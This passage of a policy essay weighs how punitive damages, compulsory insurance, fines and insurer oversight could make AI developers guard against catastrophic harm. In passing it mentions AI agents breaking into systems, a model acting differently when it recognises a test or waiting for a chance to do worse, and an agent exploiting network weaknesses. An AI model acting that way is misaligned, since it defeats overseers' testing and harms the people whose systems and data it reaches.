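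The same method could change the decision of the developer with $20 billion. A $100 billion disaster would leave $80 billion unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $800 million a year without the safeguard and $400 million with it. Suppose the model also causes an average of one small accident a year that reveals the danger. If courts charge the developer for the unpaid risk after each of these accidents, the safeguard saves it $400 million a year in punitive damages and $100 million in ordinary damages. That $500 million equals the expected harm the safeguard prevents, so the developer buys it.

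Finally, Weil would make developers buy liability insurance before they release a dangerous model, and the required coverage would rise with the model's capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy couldn't release the model unless its investors provided enough capital to cover the risk. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and prior regulation. That seems right, because an official would have to estimate, before anyone had been hurt, the worst harm a model could do.

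### Whether smaller accidents come first

If the small accident in the example happened only once in ten years, each award would have to be ten times as large, or $8 billion without the safeguard, which the developer could still pay. If it happened once in 50 years, the award would have to be $40 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

Weil recognizes this limit. He writes that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount insurers will cover, but if there are only ten, they can cover only ten times that amount. If insurers will cover at most $10 billion, punitive damages could cover harms of up to $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. He says that if governments have strong reasons to think smaller accidents are unlikely, they might need to consider requiring approval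 for models before release, as they do for drugs.

One of his suggestions would make the awards too small. He proposes measuring Cₜ by the harm the system has actually done, which would set total punitive damages at N whenever a smaller accident occurred. But if only one dangerous system in ten causes a smaller accident first, a developer of a dangerous system expects to pay only a tenth of N. The clinical trial award would then have to be $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

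The premise that warnings come before disasters looks fairly good for hacking by AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models were the kind of warning Weil has in mind, since agents with the same abilities might have reached a hospital or a power grid. Other disasters may come without warning. A terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen might succeed the first time. Weil also worries that a capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse.

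Companies might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. After the clinical trial case, a developer could train its model not to deceive trial participants without reducing its broader tendency to deceive people. Weil concedes this possibility in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His formula partly addresses the problem because fewer small accidents mean a smaller Cₜ and a larger award for each remaining one, but a company that eliminated them would pay nothing.

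### Whether courts could set the award

The $2 billion award depends on the jury's finding of a 0.2% risk. At 0.02%, the award would be $200 million, and at 2%, $20 billion. Experts disagree by at least this much. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. Those estimates are for AI as a whole, but a jury would have to estimate the risk from a single system.

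Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. He also says that a regulator would have to estimate the same risk before seeing how the system fails. This second point is a strong objection to having regulators decide whether to approve a model, but a weaker one to requiring simple safeguards, such as backups that an agent can't delete.

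His first point fails if awards can exceed a company's assets. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $20 billion. The average award is still $2 billion, but a company with only $5 billion would pay an average of $500 million.

Weil suggests that tests of models could help juries. For each route to a catastrophe, experts would multiply the chance that the model is capable of following it by the chance that it would do so. If these were 10% and 2%, the risk from that route would be 0.2%. The sum of these risks would be a minimum, because it would leave out routes that nobody had thought of. The chance that a model would follow a route is harder to measure than the chance that it could, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

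American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would rule them out in most strict liability cases. The Supreme Court also limits their size under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it struck down an award 145 times the ordinary damages and said few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court added that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case, and that includes nearly everyone at risk in Weil's example.

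The best precedent for Weil is probably TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But the ordinary damages were only $19,000, and the defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil hopes that a statute warning companies in advance would satisfy the Court. Such a statute might answer the complaint that companies had no fair notice, but not the objection to punishing them for risks to people outside the lawsuit. He thinks courts are unlikely to make the change on their own and acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

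### Whether companies would respond

The prospect of punitive damages won't worry a company whose leaders think a catastrophe is impossible, unless they expect a jury to disagree. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer would be more cautious and would charge for the risk from the start. Insurance would also matter for small developers, because a company with $500 million can't pay a $2 billion award, and the judgment-proof problem would reappear in the cases meant to solve it. For both kinds of company, the plan depends on whether insurers will cover them and on what conditions.

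### Who else could pay

A government could allow only rich companies to develop dangerous models. In the earlier example, a company with more than $60 billion would buy the safeguard under strict liability. But Shavell warns that minimum asset rules exclude people who could operate responsibly, and repeats the warning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). A chemical plant might be able to do several million dollars of damage but have an expected cost of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who could easily pay the $100,000. A high minimum for AI would limit development to a few of the world's largest companies.

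Courts could instead make parent companies or investors pay. Shavell says this reduces risk if they have assets and can control what the company does. A parent that puts dangerous work into a small subsidiary meets both conditions, and a large investor with a say over releases might too. A complaint filed against OpenAI in December 2025, which Ramakrishnan cites, alleges that Microsoft approved the release of the GPT-4o model through a joint safety board. If that is true, there is a good argument that Microsoft should share the liability. The argument is much weaker for a pension fund that owns 0.1% of a developer and can't see its test results.

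Friedman would make rival developers pay whatever the responsible company can't. Suppose the developer in the example has four rivals, each with $20 billion. Together they would owe the unpaid $80 billion, so the safeguard would save them $400 million a year in expected payments. They would gain even if they each paid $75 million to buy it for the developer. No rival would pay the full $300 million alone, because each saves only $100 million, so they would have to cooperate. Friedman therefore suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

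This is a clever way to make companies watch one another, but they would need to know about each other's risks, which they usually keep secret. Friedman would set each company's share with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These measure a company's size better than its caution. A $16 trillion disaster would also cost more than all five companies own together.

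### Prison for executives

The threat of prison doesn't depend on how much a company owns. An executive who might go to prison has a strong reason to spend $300 million of the shareholders' money on a safeguard. For this reason, Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible remedies, but notes that punishments such as prison are costly to society.

Prison sentences also have a maximum, so once an executive faces life in prison, the law can't add much punishment for a disaster that would kill a million people instead of a thousand. Like a company that avoids testing, an executive may be legally safer not knowing how large the danger is. An executive who takes all the personal risk of a release and gets little of the benefit might also block useful products.

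Criminal penalties are better suited to specific acts, such as lying to a regulator about test results or switching off a required safeguard. But they can apply only if a law already required honest reports or that particular safeguard.

### Fines for creating a risk

Drunk drivers break the law even if they get home safely. A government could similarly charge AI developers for creating a risk, without waiting for an accident. In the example, it might charge the developer each year for the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, which is $800 million without the safeguard and $400 million with it. Counting its lower expected damages, the company would save $500 million a year by buying the safeguard, as it would under Weil's plan. Unlike Weil's plan, the charge wouldn't require a smaller accident, a jury or a victim.

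The charge has an advantage over a rule that simply requires the safeguard, because it would make companies pay for the harm the safeguard doesn't prevent. Shavell points out that companies that only have to follow safety rules don't pay for that harm, so they may do too much of a risky activity.

But to calculate the charge, an agency would need to know that the model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and that the safeguard would halve the risk. It would also have to inspect the safeguard to make sure it worked. Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, told AXRP that a similar tax wouldn't work well for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If officials could measure the danger perfectly at release, he said, they could simply decide whether to allow the model.

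It would be easier to fine companies for specific conduct, such as skipping a required test or connecting a hacking agent to the open internet. The EU's AI Act already partly does this, since the Commission can fine a developer that fails to evaluate or reduce systemic risks, even if nobody has been hurt. The fine follows the breach, but officials must write the standard beforehand and check compliance before any harm occurs, so this is a form of prior regulation.

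## Whether insurers can turn later liability into earlier precaution

Weil would require developers to insure dangerous models before release because he expects insurers to be more cautious than the companies they cover. In other industries too, an insurer that will have to pay for a company's accidents has reason to estimate how likely they are, charge more for risky practices, insist on safeguards and refuse to cover the riskiest companies. The prospect of liability would then lead insurers, instead of officials, to write safety requirements before any harm occurs.

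### How insurance changes the incentive

On its own, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful. The company in the earlier example could cause a $10 million accident, and a $150,000 safeguard would cut the annual chance of one from 4% to 1%. If the company is fully insured and its premium doesn't depend on the safeguard, buying the safeguard saves it nothing. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. An insurer can respond by inspecting the company and charging less if it has the safeguard, or by setting a deductible, which makes the company pay the first part of any loss.

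| Arrangement | What the safeguard saves the company each year | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $300,000 in expected damages | Yes |
| Full cover at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, priced after an inspection | $300,000 in premiums | Yes |
| Company pays the first $2 million | $60,000 in expected damages | No |
| Company pays the first $6 million | $180,000 in expected damages | Yes |

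With a deductible of d dollars and an otherwise flat premium, the safeguard is worth 0.03d a year to the company, so d has to exceed $5 million for the company to adopt it. A deductible that large leaves the company uninsured for half of the loss. Inspection works even when the company is fully insured, but only if the insurer can recognize a good safeguard and the inspection costs less than the safeguard's net saving of $150,000 a year. A $20,000 inspection would be worthwhile here, but not at a shop whose chatbot could do only $10,000 of harm.

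Even perfect inspection only restores the care that an uninsured company would take if it expected to pay in full. To do better than liability alone, insurers have to correct some other failing, such as the company's overconfidence or lack of assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents but didn't fund the paper.

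### What an insurer needs

To set a premium, an insurer needs some idea of how often losses happen and how large they are. Insurers usually get this from past claims, but when there are few, they sometimes model the causes instead, as they do with hurricanes. They also need a limit on the largest loss and, above all, customers who don't all suffer losses at once.

Shared failures make insurance expensive even when the insurer knows the odds exactly. An insurer must hold enough capital K to pay claims in a bad year, and its investors expect a rate of return r on that capital. If each of n customers has a chance p of losing L, each premium must be about pL + rK/n, before office costs.

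Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, and the insurer's investors want a 10% annual return on their capital. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $3 million. Another $10 million of capital would cover the losses in nearly every year, and each customer would pay about $11,000 a year. If a shared flaw instead gives all the companies the same 1% annual chance of failing together, the insurer needs about $990 million of extra capital, and each customer has to pay about $109,000. Few companies would pay that to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. An insurer may therefore refuse to cover a risk even when it knows the probability and size of the loss.

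### The dispute over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the best-known case for insurers, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do much of what regulators do, because both must judge how likely harm is and which precautions are worthwhile. For example, car insurers track how people drive, and property insurers rate building codes and press towns to enforce better ones. Fire insurers also encouraged brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and property insurers funded safety standards for electrical equipment, according to an essay for LawAI, a legal research institute.

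Insurers have reason to reduce risk, even though risk creates demand for their product. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents before the renewal date saves it money. Lower risk also lets it win customers with lower premiums. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer.

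Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that they often don't. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the next year. Insurers in competitive markets therefore have less reason to invest in prevention. Abraham and Schwarcz also regard deductibles as a lack of insurance rather than as regulation by insurers, which seems right when the deductible has to be half the loss.

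Liability insurers can also save money by reducing lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research finding that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on how to avoid being sued, and that cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information after a breach. An AI insurer that did the same would make the audit trail worse. This is one reason Trout prefers clear and strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court and makes preventing accidents a better investment.

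Both sides can point to real cases, so they mostly disagree about which kinds of risk insurers handle well. Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialized insurers can be quite effective. Comparing AI with fuel tanks, computer systems and nuclear reactors gives some idea of how well insurers might handle its risks.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Old steel tanks under gas stations rust and leak fuel into groundwater. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argue that neither fines after a leak nor safety rules worked well on their own, because small owners could go bankrupt instead of paying and agencies had too few inspectors to check every tank. Federal law required owners to show that they could pay for a leak, typically up to $500,000 or $1 million. Many states met this requirement for them through public funds,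 which usually charged about the same for a new tank as for a rusty one.

Michigan's fund ran out of money and stopped taking new claims in 1995, so owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for tanks likely to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records to compare Michigan with places where a state fund continued to pay. Their companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, as owners closed or replaced their worst tanks before they failed. This prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved over $400 million, or about $130,000 per leak.

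This is some of the best evidence that insurers can make companies take precautions. But the study compares private insurance with a public fund whose charges barely reflected risk, not with ordinary liability, and federal safety standards for tanks applied throughout. The evidence applies more directly to the pooled compensation funds that Tran considers for AI. If every developer paid the same fee, such a fund could compensate victims while giving developers no reason to be careful.

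Tanks are also unusually easy to insure. They leak one at a time, a cleanup seldom costs more than the policy covers, and an insurer can learn most of what it needs from a tank's age and construction. Nothing about an AI agent itself indicates its risk as well, but insurers might be able to judge that risk about as accurately from a few simple features of the systems around it, such as whether it can access the backups.

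### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because both cover software failures that can affect many companies at once. It has done well as a business. Insurers judge their pricing by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, and usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but Trout reports that American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4% that year. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when criminals took advantage of the move to remote work, but later fell back.

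Insurers kept their loss ratio low partly by excluding or limiting coverage of the worst events. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that most damage from malicious cyberattacks is uninsured, and expects insurers to need decades to build a good record of claims. The low loss ratio therefore shows only that insurers could price the part of cyber risk they agreed to cover.

Cyber insurers have a weaker record as regulators. In a 2025 study, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and that their requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. Insurers may even have financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, is more favorable and credits insurers' requirements with improving security across many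 companies. Both views may be partly right. Many insurers won't cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. This precaution is useful and easy to check, but insurers can't easily check the overall security of a company's network.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power plants without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer enough of it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, capped their liability and promised federal money above what insurers would pay. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the cover. For large commercial reactors, a second layer of private cover has since replaced the federal money.

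| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor operator in the country, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual installments |
| Above both | Nobody automatically, though Congress has committed itself to considering further relief | No set amount |

The first two layers total about $16 billion, the limit of operators' liability. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $188 billion, including dismantling the plant. If an American accident cost that much, the two layers would cover less than a tenth of it.

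Within those limits, the insurers behave much as Ben-Shahar and Logue would predict. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports. It also set prices with almost no accidents to learn from. A 1981 study found that its premiums implied serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation, roughly 100 times the rate in the government's latest estimate. Worldwide, five reactors have melted down in around 20,000 years of operation, or about one per 4,000 years. The insurers' estimate therefore looks about ten times too high, which is a safer error for an insurer than underestimating the risk, and the government's looks about ten times too low.

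But insurance didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators had been liable for one another's accidents since Congress created the second layer in 1975, yet they set up a joint safety body only after the accident. This is a bad sign for Friedman's proposal to make rival AI developers pay what the responsible company can't.

The new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. Operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but adds that the government's power to revoke licenses supported it. Reactors also needed a license before they could operate, so insurers supplemented prior approval and never had to replace it.

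### A mandate for frontier AI

Trout's framework has two conditions: companies would otherwise take too little care, and insurers are in a position to change that. He thinks frontier developers clearly meet the first because they could cause more harm than they could pay for, they are racing one another, and startup founders tend to be overconfident. The second depends on several features of the market.

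| Where insurers reduce harm most | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, who are worth inspecting closely | Yes |
| Possible losses too large for the insurer to wait and learn from claims | Yes, but insurers usually refuse or exclude such risks |
| Clear and strict liability | Not yet |
| A specialized insurer, preferably a mutual | Not at the necessary scale |
| Little competition, so that the insurer keeps the benefit of prevention | No |

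Trout therefore wants the government to require insurance, but only from a few leading developers and only for named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. It couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would bring in no independent judgment. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He hopes developers would then form a mutual insurer, and the government could threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if developers didn't. He thinks a broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data on everything else.

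This plan would improve information more than incentives. The developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Its $300 million safeguard would halve that chance, but would reduce the expected payout on a $2 billion policy by only $10 million a year. Even if the insurer passed all of that on as a discount, the safeguard would be far too expensive for the company. The insurer is in effect judgment-proof too, because the policy limit caps its losses. It might still insist on cheap safeguards that an overconfident developer had neglected, which could be valuable in itself.

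Trout recognizes that successful private regulation might discourage the government from developing its own expertise. The plan also needs rules before any harm occurs, because officials would have to choose the companies, name the catastrophes and make insurance compulsory.

### Paying twice for the same injury

Trout favors strict liability partly because it makes insurers focus on prevention. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. Geistfeld (2026) explains in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that a company's liability insurance then duplicates that cover, and customers pay for both because the company raises its prices. Negligence law has the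 same problem, but strict liability would make it much larger by letting many more victims claim.

Strict liability can make an AI product safer and still leave the public worse off. Suppose it raises the product's prices by $8 million a year, of which $4 million goes back to victims in damages and the rest goes to lawyers and insurers. The public is then $1 million worse off if the rule prevents $3 million of injuries, and $1 million better off if it prevents $5 million.

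Geistfeld's argument is strongest for physical injuries to a product's own customers, who tend to have health insurance and pay the higher prices. It is weaker for outsiders who weren't buying the product, like Hugging Face, and for losses that victims seldom insure, such as those from most cyberattacks. A legislature could use strict liability for the catastrophes that concern Trout and keep negligence for ordinary injuries.

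### The market in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI. More than 60 of them filed for AI exclusions this year, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of a false accusation.

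An insurer that files an AI exclusion may still cover AI. AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND, a research organization, found that most insurers hadn't taken a position either way. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it has an interest in a high figure. But if the figure is even roughly right, insurers are carrying a large risk without charging for it or asking customers to reduce it.

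Cyber insurers find agents difficult to cover because most of their policies are written for security events such as break-ins. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes customers' data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. Most are clarifying how their policies apply instead of adding exclusions. Some are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once, or for agents that make costly decisions while working as designed.

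Specialists have begun to sell insurance written for AI. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover. AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires customers to meet a safety standard, with outside testers checking compliance every quarter. A startup called Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). These companies are turning later liability into earlier precaution, but on a small scale. OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million of cover for new AI risks.

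### Whether more data would be enough

The exclusions could mean that AI is too unpredictable to price, or only that insurers haven't yet seen enough claims. Data are scarce. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that Allianz ranks AI as businesses' second-biggest concern, but that AI isn't among the top 20 causes of claims. Allianz thinks insurers record many AI losses under other headings, such as cyberattacks, and that most insurers aren't set up to track them. Some of the missing data may therefore already be in insurers' files.

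Public records are a poor basis for estimating claim rates. RAND examined one database with 713 generative AI incidents and another with 249 lawsuits. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 599 of the incidents, and 150 of the lawsuits concerned copyright or how developers trained their models, which leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits of all other kinds. An insurer needs about 400 independent claims to estimate a claim rate to within 10% with 95% confidence. It also needs to know how many systems were in use, which neither count includes.

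Randomness in an agent's outputs doesn't prevent pricing, since insurers price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn down. The nuclear insurers also offered cover with almost no accidents to learn from, so a shortage of claims needn't rule out insurance if the insurer can inspect its customers and limit what it pays. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, and that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They recommend treating each kind of liability separately, and an insurer would not put a wrong refund and a mass copyright claim in the same category. That answers one of Allen's arguments, that AI losses have no stable average because they have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

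More data won't help insurers much with failures that hit many policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Knowing the exact chance of that mistake would not reduce the capital an insurer needs to survive it. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* mentions catastrophe bonds as one suggestion. Investors who buy these bonds lose money if a disaster happens, which spreads the loss well beyond insurance companies, though the investors would still want to know the odds.

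Past claims can't prepare insurers for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well with risks they recognized, even without good estimates, but that the September 11 attacks and the pandemic lockdowns caught many of them unprepared. AI also changes faster than most things insurers cover, so past claims may be a poor guide to newer models.

The exclusions therefore seem to have more than one cause. For ordinary losses at a single company, such as a deleted database, the main obstacle is probably a shortage of data, and cover should improve as claims accumulate. For a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use, the obstacle is the size of the combined loss. That obstacle will probably last, since most cyber insurance policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe after more than 20 years.

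### What CSIS proposes

Allen makes four proposals to bring insurers back. The first is a national incident database, with voluntary, anonymous reports modeled on aviation's and compulsory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The second is a group of federal and state officials who would advise on how broad exclusions should be and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London required its insurers to do this for cyber risks from 2020. Requiring it for AI would probably lead to some new exclusions, but companies would at least know that they lacked cover.

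His third proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophes, layered like the one for nuclear power. He cites a sketch from AIUC's report in which private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, the AI industry would fund a pool in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only above that. Allen would collect incident data first, because nobody could judge how large the layers should be without it. A backstop would make insurers more willing to offer cover, but protecting developers from the largest losses could also make them less careful unless the government charged for it or set conditions.

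The fourth proposal would license independent organizations to check AI systems against safety standards, so that insurers could see what they were covering. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for Allen's paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the checkers and that the main bills ban the checkers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but checkers would still be tempted to please the clients who pay them. An insurer that loses money when the checker is wrong has a better reason to be strict.

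Connecticut will start a pilot program in July 2027 in which the state sets safety outcomes, up to five licensed organizations work out how to test for them, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in court. Participation is voluntary, but an insurer could make it a condition of coverage.
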